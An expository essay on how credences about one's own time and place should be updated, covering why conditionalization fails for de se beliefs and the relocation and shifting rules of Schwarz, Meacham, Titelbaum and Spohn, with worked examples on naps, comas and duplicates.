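# Santorio's "Cognitive relocation": how beliefs about one's own place and time should change

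## Why the standard rule fails for beliefs about the present time and place

Self-locating beliefs, also called *de se* beliefs (from the Latin for "about oneself"), are beliefs about who, where or when one is, such as that it is noon, that this is the fifth floor, or that I am next in the queue. They can stop being true, whereas a belief about what the world is like, such as that lead has the atomic number 82, stays true if it was ever true. Someone who rightly believes at noon that it is noon has to stop believing it a minute later, even if she has made no mistakes.

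Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability to study rational belief, has a standard rule for revising beliefs in response to new evidence, called conditionalization. The rule fails for beliefs that go out of date. Philosophers have proposed several replacements, and "Cognitive relocation", by Paolo Santorio of the University of Maryland, offers one for cases in which the believer's own position in the world changes. The requirements for a replacement depend on exactly how conditionalization fails.

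### Beliefs that no description of the world captures

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Then Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with this story, which dates from 1979, because it is surprisingly hard to state what Perry came to believe at that moment. The belief that made him stop and rearrange the sack was the one he would express with the word "I". He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he had kept walking. He could also have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking, if he had not realized that he was John Perry. Every other customer could believe the same thing about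 John Perry without touching a cart.

So Perry's new belief cannot be expressed as an *uncentered proposition*, a claim about the world whose truth does not depend on who considers it or when. David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) makes the same point with two imaginary gods. Both know exactly which possible world (complete way for things to be) they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Although they have no more facts about their world to learn, neither knows which of the two he is.

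A critic might answer that the gods do lack a fact about the world. Perhaps there is a second world, exactly like theirs except that the two gods have traded places, and neither god knows which of the two worlds is his. Lewis replied that telling them would not help. A god who knows he is not in the swapped world still does not know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

Philosophers usually model a belief as the set of possible worlds the believer has not ruled out. The gods have ruled out every world but one, so the model needs finer possibilities. Lewis found them in W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat running from a dog and wanting to be on a roof. If a world contains two similar cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, whether the cat has what it wants depends on which cat it is. Quine therefore suggested marking a point in the world. A *centered world*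 is now usually defined as a possible world together with an individual and a time in it, so one possible world can supply many centered ones. The belief that it is 9 a.m. is then the set of centered worlds in which the marked time is 9 a.m.

Lewis described an insomniac who knows the date and knows that he will be awake until morning, asking himself the time. At 3:49 a.m. he doesn't know that it is 3:49 a.m. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) points out in *Integrating centred information* that the senses always give information relative to the perceiver's own time and place. Someone looking at a red wall learns that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not the date or his own name, because the light-sensitive cells in the eye respond in the same way wherever and whenever light strikes them. If evidence is itself centered, a theory of belief change can hardly put off dealing with centered beliefs.

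### What conditionalization does

A *credence* is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A believer spreads a total credence of 1 over the possibilities, and her credence in a claim is the sum of what she gives to the possibilities in which it holds. Conditionalization fixes what her credence in any claim A should become once she has learned some evidence E, and nothing else:

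new P(A) = old P(A and E) / old P(E)

In practice she drops every possibility that E excludes and scales up her credences in the rest until they sum to 1. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, gives a simple case. Marilynn knows that someone has thrown a fair die and that a loudspeaker is about to announce whether it came up odd or even. Her credence in a three is 1/6. The loudspeaker announces "odd", which she had given a credence of 1/2, so her new credence in a three is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

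The scaling leaves the surviving possibilities in the same proportions as before. Suppose a man has credence 0.5 that an unsigned letter came from Ann, 0.3 that it came from Ben and 0.2 that it came from Carl. He then learns that Ann didn't send it. His credence rises to 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Carl, so Ben is still one and a half times as likely as Carl. That seems right, since the news about Ann had no bearing on which of the other two sent the letter.

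The formula also makes certainties permanent. If old P(A) is 1, then A holds throughout the possibilities where E holds, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and new P(A) is 1. If old P(A) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0, so new P(A) is 0. A believer who follows the rule can therefore lose possibilities but never gain any. This is appropriate for beliefs about the atomic number of lead, because that number doesn't change as evidence accumulates.

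### What goes wrong at two o'clock

Suppose a woman looks at a watch she knows is accurate. It reads 1:00, and she is certain that it is 1:00. An hour later it reads 2:00, and she should now believe that it is 2:00.

Conditionalization cannot take someone from being certain at 1:00 that it is 1:00 to believing an hour later that it is 2:00. If her new evidence is that it is now 2:00, the formula requires dividing by zero, because at 1:00 she gave that claim credence 0. If her evidence is something she did think possible at 1:00, such as that a telephone is ringing, the formula leaves her certain that it is still 1:00. A careful person usually gives up a certainty because she has forgotten something or has to correct an earlier mistake, but neither reason applies here.

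In Titelbaum's version of the case, Olga wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m.", which means that it reset during the night. She is sure it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to find it reading "2 p.m." When she first woke, she was certain that the clock did not read 2 p.m., so her credence in the new evidence was zero. Titelbaum notes that because the formula always divides by this credence, it can leave any of Olga's later credences undefined, including those that aren't about the time.

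The standard rule fails even when the believer is uncertain of the time. Suppose the woman has lost her watch and gives credence 3/4 to its being 1:00 and 1/4 to its being 2:00. She then listens to a recording that she knows lasts exactly an hour. Afterwards she should give credence 3/4 to its being 2:00 and 1/4 to its being 3:00. She can now be sure that it is 2:00 or later. Before the recording she gave that claim credence 1/4, all of it on 2:00, so she can conditionalize on it without dividing by zero. But doing so makes her certain that it is 2:00, when her credence should be only 3/4.

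Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of the rule allows evidence to raise a credence without making anything certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Namjoong Kim showed in 2009 that this version fails just as badly for centered propositions.

### Lewis's "very little"

In the paper that brought centered worlds into the theory of belief, Lewis asked what happens to decision theory, the theory of how beliefs and desires together make an action rational, if all attitudes are *de se*. He answered "Very little", because centered worlds simply replace worlds and "All else is just as before." Later writers have criticized the paper for this answer.

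Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, calls this answer untenable. Meacham takes "all else" to include conditionalization and gives the example of a person in front of an accurate clock. At 9:00 the person becomes certain that it is 9:00, and conditionalization would require them to still be certain of that at 9:01.

This argument against the rule is hard to fault, but it is less clear that it counts against Lewis. Schwarz's *Lewis on updating and self-location* gives several reasons for doubt. The failure is obvious enough that Lewis is unlikely to have missed it. His remark concerns decision theory, which may not need a rule for changing beliefs at all. In the late 1970s it was controversial whether conditionalization was the only such rule, and Lewis had elsewhere been sceptical that it was. In a 1996 footnote, he also describes seeing the time just before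 midnight, turning out the light, and lying awake while his credence gradually shifts from "it is before midnight" to "it is after midnight". He thought it far from obvious that conditionalization, or even Jeffrey's version of it, could describe this.

The footnote is the best of these reasons, though it comes seventeen years after the remark. Lewis had already discussed an insomniac in the 1979 paper, but only to show what a person can fail to know. He did not ask how the insomniac's credences should change during the night. Schwarz admits that the same passage goes on to mention probabilities changing "under the impact of" perception, which does sound like updating. He concludes only that the evidence for the usual reading is meager, which seems fair.

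Most of the remark has held up. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, finds that all the main interpretations of probability extend to centered propositions, and that only updating by conditionalization seems to cause problems. Credences over centered worlds behave like any others at a single moment; the difficulty is in updating them from one moment to the next.

### Attempts to keep the rule

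One way to keep using conditionalization is to avoid words like "now", roughly as Titelbaum does in his treatment of Olga. When she first wakes, she can ask how likely it is that her *second* waking will be in the afternoon, given that the clock then reads 2 p.m. Nothing in that question goes out of date, so she can safely apply conditionalization to it. When she wakes again, she knows that this is her second waking, so she can apply the answer to "it is now afternoon". The method requires a description that Olga is certain applies to the present moment and no other. Lewis's insomniac, whose state of mind hardly changes all night, may have no such description.

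Another way is to start each update from something other than yesterday's credences. Meacham describes a version of the rule that always starts from *hypothetical priors*, the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence, and rules out whatever her present evidence excludes. A possibility that was ruled out earlier can then return. The woman with the watch never removed 2:00 from her priors, so at 2:00 she can believe that it is 2:00.

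A drawback of this rule is that a person's earlier opinions no longer constrain her later ones. Meacham imagines someone who cannot tell whether she lives in world A or world B, and who at 9:00 gives each a probability of 1/2. If a minute passes and she learns nothing that favours either, she should surely still give each 1/2. But "A at 9:01" and "B at 9:01" are new possibilities with their own priors, and nothing in the rule makes those priors equal. She could therefore become more confident in A merely because a minute had passed. To prevent this, Meacham has to add a further principle linking each possibility to the one that continues it.

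An essay on the forum LessWrong, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, similarly defends conditionalization. It treats a person as a series of momentary agents, each of which takes the previous agent's beliefs as evidence from a trustworthy source. Every agent conditionalizes, and none has to give credence to a possibility it has already ruled out. But the agent at 2:00 has to know that it comes an hour after the agent at 1:00, and the original formula left out how one's present position relates to the earlier one.

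Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, resists the search for new norms in cases where only the time has changed. Bradley's main thesis is that, in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should not change one's beliefs about unchanging matters. The example of the woman with the watch fits this thesis, since her views about the world at large can stay the same, but her belief about the hour still needs a rule. By 2022, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported a general consensus that both conditionalization and Jeffrey's version need amending or supplementing in some way.

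### Learning something and being somewhere else

Schwarz (2008), in *How to change one's mind*, distinguishes between learning something about one's present situation and having to change one's beliefs because the situation itself has changed.

Conditionalization works well for the first, even when what she learns is *de se*. Perry in the supermarket had some low credence that he himself was the messy shopper. When he noticed the sack, he could rule out the possibilities in which he was somebody else. Similarly, a passenger who has lost track of time on a long flight can rule out other times when she sees a clock. In both cases, the remaining possibilities were already open to them beforehand.

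Titelbaum gives an example in which someone's beliefs need to change only because time passes. She is at home on the couch in the dark, with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. She learns nothing new about the world, but she still has to update her beliefs about what time it is.

Learning something and changing one's situation nearly always happen together. This is true even in the example of Marilynn and her die, a textbook success for conditionalization. Before the loudspeaker announcement, Marilynn was certain that it was still to come, and afterwards she is certain that it is over. Her credence that the announcement is over therefore rises from 0 to 1, which conditionalization forbids. The calculation came out right because it left that claim out. Titelbaum shows that the omission does no harm here, since at each stage Marilynn knows whether the claim is true.

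In Meacham's two-world case, the woman has to both rule out a world and update the time. Suppose she gives worlds A and B a credence of 1/2 each at 9:00, then learns at 9:01 that she is not in B. She should now be certain that she is in A and that it is 9:01. If she only ruled out B, she would be certain that she is in A but that it is still 9:00. If she only moved her credences forward a minute, she would still give B a credence of 1/2.

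## Santorio's proposal and how credences are relocated

In "Cognitive relocation", Santorio proposes a way to do the part of this task that conditionalization cannot. The paper is not among the ten works listed under Santorio's name on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, so the account of relocation below is reconstructed from similar published rules, and its formulas should not be attributed to Santorio.

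Under rules of this kind, a believer keeps her old credences but attaches them to new positions, as the woman who had lost her watch needed to do while her recording played.

### Finding the next position

A centered world includes the whole history of its world, so it settles what happens both at the marked moment and afterward. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, gives the example of a centered world that marks Napoleon on New Year's Eve 1805, which also settles that he will die on St. Helena. Over his life, Napoleon passes through a series of centered worlds, each of which already fixes their order.

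The *successor* of a centered world is the next point in the believer's epistemic history within the same world. To relocate her credences, she takes each centered world that she thinks might be hers and moves her credence in it to its successor. She does not need to know which centered world is hers, because her actual location does not affect where the credences go.

Schwarz, in *Belief update*, places the next point at the next stage where relevant information arrives. If a believer jumped from Monday to Wednesday and conditionalized only on Wednesday's evidence, she would lose whatever she had learned on Tuesday. She can safely skip stages at which nothing relevant arrives, so the next point may be an hour or a night away.

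Titelbaum objected to this part of the rule in a 2009 comment on Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, where he wrote that he didn't really understand the talk of a "next point". Schwarz later answered that nobody needs an intuitive grip on the notion, because anyone who models a believer's life as a series of stages, with evidence arriving at particular ones, has already settled which stage follows which. This answer seems good enough for ordinary lives, but it is less helpful where someone erases a believer's memories or copies her, because then the dispute is about which model to use. Schwarz had conceded in 2008 that "successor" is "a placeholder that needs to be filled in".

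### An hour passes, and a clock strikes

A man wakes from a nap in a windowless room. He knows that it is either 1:00 or 2:00, and that the day is either wet or dry throughout. He tends to sleep longer on dry days, so he thinks rain is more likely if it is 1:00 than if it is 2:00. His credence is 0.3 that it is 1:00 on a wet day, 0.1 that it is 2:00 on a wet day, 0.2 that it is 1:00 on a dry day, and 0.4 that it is 2:00 on a dry day. His total credence in rain is therefore 0.4.

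He turns over an hourglass and watches until the sand runs out. Then he hears a clock outside strike two.

| Possibility | On waking | An hour later | After the clock strikes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, woke at 1:00 | 0.3 (now 1:00) | 0.3 (now 2:00) | 0.6 |
| Rain, woke at 2:00 | 0.1 (now 2:00) | 0.1 (now 3:00) | 0 |
| Dry, woke at 1:00 | 0.2 (now 1:00) | 0.2 (now 2:00) | 0.4 |
| Dry, woke at 2:00 | 0.4 (now 2:00) | 0.4 (now 3:00) | 0 |

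During the hour, every entry moves to a later time and keeps its number. His credence in rain stays at 0.4, as it should, since he learns nothing about the weather from watching sand. The move could not have changed it, because each credence goes to a later moment in the same world, without changing any world's total. For the same reason, his credence in every other uncentered proposition stays the same, including his credence of 0.5 that he woke at 1:00.

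His credences about the present time do change. His credence that it is 3:00 rises from 0 to 0.5, and his credence that it is 1:00 falls from 0.5 to 0.

When the clock strikes two, he conditionalizes in the usual way and rules out the two possibilities in which it is now 3:00. His credence in rain rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. He learns from the two strokes that he woke at 1:00, and he already thought on waking that rain was 60% likely if it was 1:00.

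If he had left out the move and simply conditionalized his waking credences on "it is 2:00", he would have kept the entries 0.1 and 0.4, and his credence in rain would have *fallen* to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. That is the right credence for someone who woke at 2:00, but he has just learned from the clock that he didn't wake then.

So the move corrects his beliefs about the time and also changes how his credence in rain depends on the time. On waking, his credence in rain given that it is 2:00 was 0.2. After the move it is 0.6, and conditionalizing on its being 2:00 then makes 0.6 his actual credence in rain.

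### Schwarz's rule

Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, combines these two steps into a general rule, the closest published counterpart to relocation. If E is all of the believer's new evidence, then for any claim A:

new P(A) = relocated P(A and E) / relocated P(E)

This is the conditionalization formula with relocated credences in place of the old ones. It gives no answer if the believer had ruled out getting this evidence at her next position, because it would then require dividing by zero.

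In the discussion of Titelbaum, Schwarz had already stated the rule another way:

new P(A) = old P(next A, given next E)

Here "next A" means that A will be true at the believer's next position. The two versions agree whenever each position has exactly one successor. On waking, the man could have asked how likely rain was, supposing it would be 2:00 when the sand ran out. His answer would have been 0.3/0.5, the same 0.6. He can therefore conditionalize before moving if he first restates his evidence as a claim about what comes next. If he conditionalized on "it is 2:00" and then moved, he would get 0.2 again.

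The second version also shows why the standard rule works so well for most purposes. If the truth of A and E cannot change, as with claims about how a die landed, then "next A" is true exactly when A is, and likewise for E, so Schwarz's rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Schwarz therefore keeps conditionalization and adds an operation to it. Spohn, in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, also keeps conditionalization and proposes two further rules for changes that come through the inner sense of time. Santorio's stated aim fits the relocating step in Schwarz's rule, but it does not settle whether Santorio keeps conditionalization as a separate step for new evidence or uses one operation for both relocation and new evidence.

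Schwarz notes that engineers and computer scientists had long used something like this two-step process before he and Christopher Meacham arrived at it in philosophy. Titelbaum evidently found such rediscovery common. In the abstract of a 2016 survey, reproduced on PhilArchive, he pleads with anyone about to propose a rule for self-locating credences to read the survey first, hoping to prevent further "re-inventing" of old rules.

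Titelbaum's own method, which Olga used for her blinking clock, is closely related to Schwarz's. Schwarz classes both as "shifting rules", in which the believer's new credence in A equals her old credence that A would hold at some other point, given that her evidence would hold there. Schwarz's rule always uses the next point, while Titelbaum's uses whichever moment fits a chosen description, such as Olga's "my second waking".

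The two rules often give the same result. Schwarz imagines dozing off in a talk at 2:30 and waking to see that it is 2:50 and the talk is still going. Under either rule, his credence that the talk will run over should equal the credence he had at 2:30 that it would run over, given that it would still be going at 2:50.

The rules give different results when the description might have fitted some distant moment instead. Schwarz's example is a theory on which each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once in a lifetime, presumably an endless one. Suppose you have some experience tomorrow morning, and you pick out the present as "the time when I have this experience". Such a time was bound to come if the theory is true, but might never have come if it is false. By Titelbaum's method, the experience therefore counts in favor of the theory, as does every other experience you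 will ever have. Schwarz's rule avoids this because it depends only on how likely the experience was to come *next*, and the theory doesn't make any particular experience likelier tomorrow morning. The theory is outlandish, but it is a real drawback of Titelbaum's method that your confidence in the theory would grow steadily whatever happened.

### Relocation as a kind of imaging

Lewis had already described a way of moving probability from one possibility to another, called *imaging*, in his 1976 work on conditional sentences. Imaging on a supposition moves all the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false to the most similar possibility in which it is true.

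In the example of the man with the unsigned letter, suppose that if Ann sent it, Ben would have written had she not. Imaging on "Ann did not send it" moves all of the man's 0.5 credence that Ann sent it to Ben, who goes from 0.3 to 0.8, while Carl stays at 0.2. Conditionalization gave Ben 0.6 and Carl 0.4. Imaging is the right tool for working out who would have written if Ann hadn't, and conditionalization is the right tool for working out who did write, given that Ann didn't.

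Santorio discusses suppositions like this one in "Probabilities of Counterfactuals are Counterfactual Probabilities", using the example of a woman who considered flipping a fair coin yesterday but never did. Santorio argues that the probability of "if she had flipped it, it would have landed heads" is the probability that heads would have had in the situation where she flipped it. This thesis is about supposing things to be otherwise, though, not about time passing.

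In its general form, imaging allows a possibility to divide its probability among several others:

new P(v) = the sum, over every possibility w, of P(w) × the share of w sent to v

The shares leaving each centered world w must add up to 1, so that total credence stays the same. Relocation is the special case in which all the credence in each centered world moves to its successor. In the nap example, after the hour has passed, the credence in rain at 2:00 is 0.3 × 1 from rain at 1:00, plus 0 from each of the other three entries.

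Relocation differs from Lewis's imaging in where credence goes and how much of it moves. The man with the letter moved credence from a world in which Ann wrote to one in which Ben did, and so changed his mind about who wrote. A believer who relocates moves credence only between positions in the same world, so her opinions about the world stay the same. She also moves all of her credence. In Lewis's version, possibilities that already fit the supposition keep their credence, but when an hour passes, even the credence in possibilities where it was already 2:00 has to move to ones where it is 3:00.

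The same formula could imitate conditionalization by sending three fifths of Ann's credence to Ben and two fifths to Carl, but those fractions depend on the man's own credences in Ben and Carl. In relocation, the shares depend on how each world's history runs, so two people who disagree about the weather can still agree that 2:00 follows 1:00.

### When there is more than one next position

In ordinary life every share is 0 or 1. Schwarz needed fractional shares to handle *fission*, in which one person has two successors. Suppose a machine will scan a sleeping traveler, destroy her body, and build a copy on each of two moons. If she is certain that this will happen and each copy's position inherits all of her credence, the credences add up to 2 instead of 1.

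Meacham's 2010 remedy is to let every successor inherit the full credence and then scale the credences back within each possible world. Schwarz objects with a case in which a single world contains three people, on planets X, Y and Z, and you give credence 1/3 to being each of them. The person on Y is about to learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will split into two copies, one of whom will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. After the split, each of the four positions inherits 1/3, which is scaled back to 1/4, so your credence in being on X rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It stays at 1/2 whether you then learn that it is Monday or Tuesday.

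Meacham's rule preserves your credences about the world as a whole, but not your credence about which person in it you are, even though nothing has happened to make X more likely. Schwarz instead divides the credence assigned to the person on X between the two copies. If each gets half, or 1/6, X keeps its 1/3. Learning that it is Monday leaves you with 1/6 for X and 1/3 for Y, which scale up to 1/3 and 2/3, so X is still at 1/3.

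You need not divide your credence equally. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe, and branches have different weights. Suppose you give equal credence to two hypotheses, one on which a certain outcome has weight 0.2 and one on which it has weight 0.6. If you divide your credence in proportion to these weights, then before you look, you give 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the first hypothesis together with that outcome, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second together with it. When you see that outcome, your credence in the second hypothesis rises to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, just as it would if the weights were ordinary chances.

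Schwarz says that the shares are norms for how much credence ought to go where, not chances or degrees of belief. He doubts that anyone has yet explained why the shares should match the branch weights, and he thinks that more than one division may be permissible in many cases of fission.

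## How far to move, and whether such a rule can be justified

The man with the hourglass knew that exactly an hour had passed, but people who have slept, fainted or been absorbed in a book often don't know how much time has passed. They have a rough sense of it, and they usually had some idea beforehand of how long the gap would be. When the two disagree, a relocation rule needs to specify which one determines how far to move.

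### Pulling and pushing

In 2016 Schwarz gave names to the two possible answers. Under a *pulling* rule, the believer works out at the later time how long the gap has probably been, and moves her old credences forward by that much. If she is unsure, she divides the credence in each centered world among several later times:

new P(world w, time t) = the sum, over every interval i, of old P(w, t − i) × P(i)

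If someone was certain that it was Sunday, and now has credence 0.8 that one day has passed and 0.2 that two have, she ends up with credence 0.8 that it is Monday and 0.2 that it is Tuesday. She then conditionalizes on the rest of her evidence.

Under a *pushing* rule, the earlier credences determine the size of the move. Schwarz's own rule moves the credence in each centered world to that world's successor, whether the successor is a minute or a month away. The believer can still use her sense of time as evidence, conditionalizing on it after the move as she would with a clock reading.

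Both kinds of rule are forms of imaging. Pulling moves the same shares of credence by the same distances in every world, while with pushing the distance depends on each world's own history. Santorio's stated aim is compatible with either.

### A week or a day

Schwarz tests the two with a medical case. Doctors are about to put a patient into a coma. He is 90% confident that they will wake him after a week and 10% that they will wake him after a day. He knows that his sense of time doesn't work properly in a coma, so when he wakes he will feel that only a day or so has passed. Suppose this feeling gives probability 0.9 to one day having passed, 0.01 to a week, and the rest to other intervals.

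| Length of coma | Credence beforehand | Share pulled to the moment of waking | After pulling | After conditionalizing on having just woken | Under pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| A day | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

Pulling leaves him about 91% confident that he was out for only a day. The move itself doesn't distort his opinion about the length of the coma, but it puts nearly all of his credence in the week-long coma on moments when he would still be unconscious. When he then considers that he has just woken, he rules those moments out and loses almost all of his credence in the week-long coma.

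Schwarz takes this to refute pulling. The patient would have had the same feeling after a day as after a week, so it gives him no reason to change his mind about how long the coma lasted. The answer of 0.09 would suit a patient who had a 90% chance of feeling this way after a day-long coma and only a 1% chance after a week-long one. For that patient the feeling would be strong evidence, and a pushing rule would also give 0.09. Schwarz adds that the coma is just an extreme case of something common, since people's expectations about how long things will take rarely match their later impressions exactly.

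A defender of pulling could reply that the patient has misapplied the rule. He knows that his sense of time is useless after a coma, so he should put his considered opinion about the elapsed time into the formula instead of the raw feeling. But this would count his expectation twice. His considered opinion is 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day, so the week-long coma gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the day-long one gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and he ends up about 99% confident of a week. He could get back to 0.9 by moving his credence a week forward in the worlds where the coma lasts a week and a day forward in the others, but that is pushing rather than pulling.

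The case for pulling is stronger when the gap is a complete surprise. Suppose a woman reading in an armchair dozes off and wakes in the dark. If she had given even a small credence to falling asleep, a pushing rule can handle this, because the darkness rules out the possibilities in which she turned the page and makes those in which she slept likely. If she had been *certain* that she would stay awake, a pushing rule would require dividing by zero, while a pulling rule would still give her an answer. Few sensible people are that certain, so this advantage seems minor.

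### Moss and Spohn

Sarah Moss's *Updating as Communication* (2012) models memory as a message from an earlier self. The believer first uses what she recalls from her earlier self to form a hypothetical set of credences, then revises these in light of what she has learned since. She accounts for her change of place or time in the first step, because she has to translate a remembered opinion before she can use it. For example, a remembered "it is raining" has to become "it was raining then". Similarly, if a friend phones from abroad and says it is getting dark, the listener has to know where the friend is before concluding anything about the light at home.

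Schwarz suspects that pulling is attractive partly because of a similar comparison, with adopting an expert's opinions. In this comparison, the later self has an out-of-date record of her opinions and wonders how far to shift it. A listener with a real expert needs independent information about where she is in relation to him, and this can conflict with his views. For example, she may think she is ten meters away from him, in a place where he is sure there is nobody. Schwarz thinks some distortion is then probably unavoidable. But he denies that a believer is in this position toward her previous credences. She is updating from them, so she doesn't have to discover how they are related to her.

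Spohn also starts from the later sense of elapsed time. His core rule adds the new uncertainty about how long it has been to the old uncertainty about when it was:

new P(it is now t′) = the sum of old P(it is now t) × p(z), over all t and z with t + z = t′

Here p(z) is the probability, based on the inner sense of time, that z units have passed. In Spohn's example, someone is unsure whether the earlier day was June 6 or June 7, and whether one day or two have passed since. Suppose her credences were 0.6 in June 6 and 0.4 in June 7, and she now gives 0.7 to one day and 0.3 to two. Today is June 8 if the earlier day was June 6 and two days have passed, or if it was June 7 and one day has passed, so her credence in June 8 is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.46. June 7 gets 0.42 and June 9 gets 0.12.

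A further rule extends this to everything else she believes. For example, her credence in rain on some date, given that it is now t′, equals her earlier credence in rain on that date, given that it was then t. Spohn applies both rules before conditionalizing on new experience. If she conditionalized first, her unaided sense of time would bring back uncertainty that a look at the clock had just removed.

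Spohn illustrates the procedure with a case that Frank Arntzenius devised in 2003. A dictator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to free a prisoner within a day or keep him for three years. The guards lock him in an empty, lit cell at 6 p.m. and tell him that the light will go out just before midnight if he is to stay. At 11 p.m. the light is still on. By his own sense of time, the prisoner is 2/3 confident that it is before midnight. The light would certainly be on before midnight and has a 1/2 chance of being on afterward, so his credence that it is on now is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. When he conditionalizes on seeing it on, his credence that it is before midnight rises to 4/5. His credence that he will go free rises from 1/2 to 3/5, because it may already be past midnight, when the light would be on only if he is to be freed. If he kept perfect time, he would know that it was 11 p.m., and his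 credence that he will go free would stay at 1/2.

Spohn says his treatment of the prisoner is similar to an earlier one by Schwarz. The two approaches can agree here because the time that passes before the prisoner checks the light doesn't depend on the coin. In the coma case, the elapsed time does depend on which world the patient is in. Spohn's rules don't allow for this, since they apply the same p(z) to every world, and they give 0.09 for the patient. Spohn makes a related assumption, that uncertainty about the elapsed time is independent of the earlier uncertainty about the date. He admits he has little justification for it beyond having no idea how the one could depend on the other.

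Spohn objects in return that Schwarz's "next" leaves too much of the structure of time out of the formalism, and he doesn't see how Schwarz could use it to state the rules for the inner sense of time. But Schwarz doesn't need separate rules for that sense, because he treats it like any other.

### Accuracy and bets

Schwarz defends shifting and then conditionalizing with two arguments that philosophers already used for ordinary conditionalization. One is based on the inaccuracy of a person's credences, defined as the sum of the squared differences between her credence in each claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Schwarz proposes that among the credences that give her new evidence probability 1, she should adopt those she would have expected beforehand to be least inaccurate.

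She has to judge the new credences by how inaccurate they will be at her *next* position. If she judged tomorrow's beliefs by what is true today, believing tomorrow that it is still today would count as accurate.

The man with the hourglass shows how this works. After the move and the two strokes of the clock, the remaining possibilities are rain, with 0.3, and dry weather, with 0.2. If he adopts credence x in rain, his expected inaccuracy about rain is proportional to

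0.3 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x²

This is smallest, at 0.12, when x is 0.6, the credence given by relocation. It is 0.20 when x is 0.2, the credence given by conditionalizing without moving. In general, the minimum for any claim is at the credence given by Schwarz's rule.

The other argument uses a *diachronic Dutch book*, a set of bets offered at different times that together guarantee a loss. Pulling exposes the coma patient to one. Before the coma, a bookmaker offers him, for 89 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the coma lasts a week. He buys it because he values it at 90 cents. After he wakes, he values it at 9 cents, so he sells it back for 10. He has lost 79 cents, however long he slept, and the bookmaker needed no information that he lacked.

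No series of bets over time can guarantee a loss to a believer who follows Schwarz's rule. If she would accept a bet on A after learning E, the rule implies that she would already have accepted a matching bet beforehand. That earlier bet has the same payoffs, but it is on A being true at her next position and applies only if E is true there. Any series of bets that guaranteed her a loss over time could therefore be turned into a set of bets that guaranteed her a loss all at once. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose credences obey the laws of probability. Schwarz argued in 2012 that every systematic alternative to his rule leaves the believer open to a sure loss.

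Both arguments assume that each possibility has only one next position. If a person has several successors, people can disagree about whether to add up the successors' errors and losses. The betting argument also assumes that the believer cares only about money, accepts every bet with a positive expected payoff, and knows in advance that she will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive things. These idealizations are standard, and a defender of ordinary conditionalization can hardly object to them. A more contentious feature of the accuracy argument is that it uses a person's earlier credences to evaluate her later ones. Someone who thinks that past opinions have no authority over present ones has no reason to accept that evaluation.

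### Whether past credences matter

Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone that their rule is correct, because most philosophers don't seem to believe in rules of this kind at all. On the prevailing view, a rational person fits her beliefs to her present evidence. Her past beliefs matter only if they are part of that evidence, for instance because she remembers them.

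The view is attractive. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, observes that a rule linking past and present credences conflicts with internalism, the idea that whether someone is rational depends only on mental states she can access now. She may no longer have access to her earlier credences, and it seems harsh to call her irrational for failing to match them. Meacham finds no conflict when the person knows what her earlier credences were.

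Philosophers who hold this view could keep a version of relocation. Schwarz describes a "second-order" reading, on which the rule links a person's present credences to her present beliefs about her earlier credences. This reading gives the same results as the original rule if her memory is perfect, but different results when she can no longer tell what she used to believe.

Schwarz (2025) argues against the prevailing view in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. He asks you to imagine building an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat. On Monday, as you start work, you are confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence fits both of you equally well, the prevailing view implies that you should now be undecided about which one you are. Schwarz thinks you should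 remain confident, since you knew all week that this was coming and have learned nothing you would have considered relevant on Monday.

Santorio argues that becoming undecided would have other bad consequences. You could foresee that your beliefs would become less accurate, since you would no longer know where you were born or went to school. In a version of the case where you duplicate your whole body, you would also lose money. On Monday you would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for 60 cents. You could also manipulate your own beliefs. If you were worried that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could have someone build a hundred copies of you with harmless lumps, and you would become confident that yours was harmless.

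The lump example is the most persuasive of these because it doesn't depend on treating past opinions as authoritative. Anyone who wants beliefs to follow the evidence should be uneasy about a policy that lets people reassure themselves by making copies. But the argument assumes that the copies are not your successors in the sense that matters for updating, and Schwarz admits in a note that this is "not obvious". He also has little hope of persuading anyone already committed to the opposing view.

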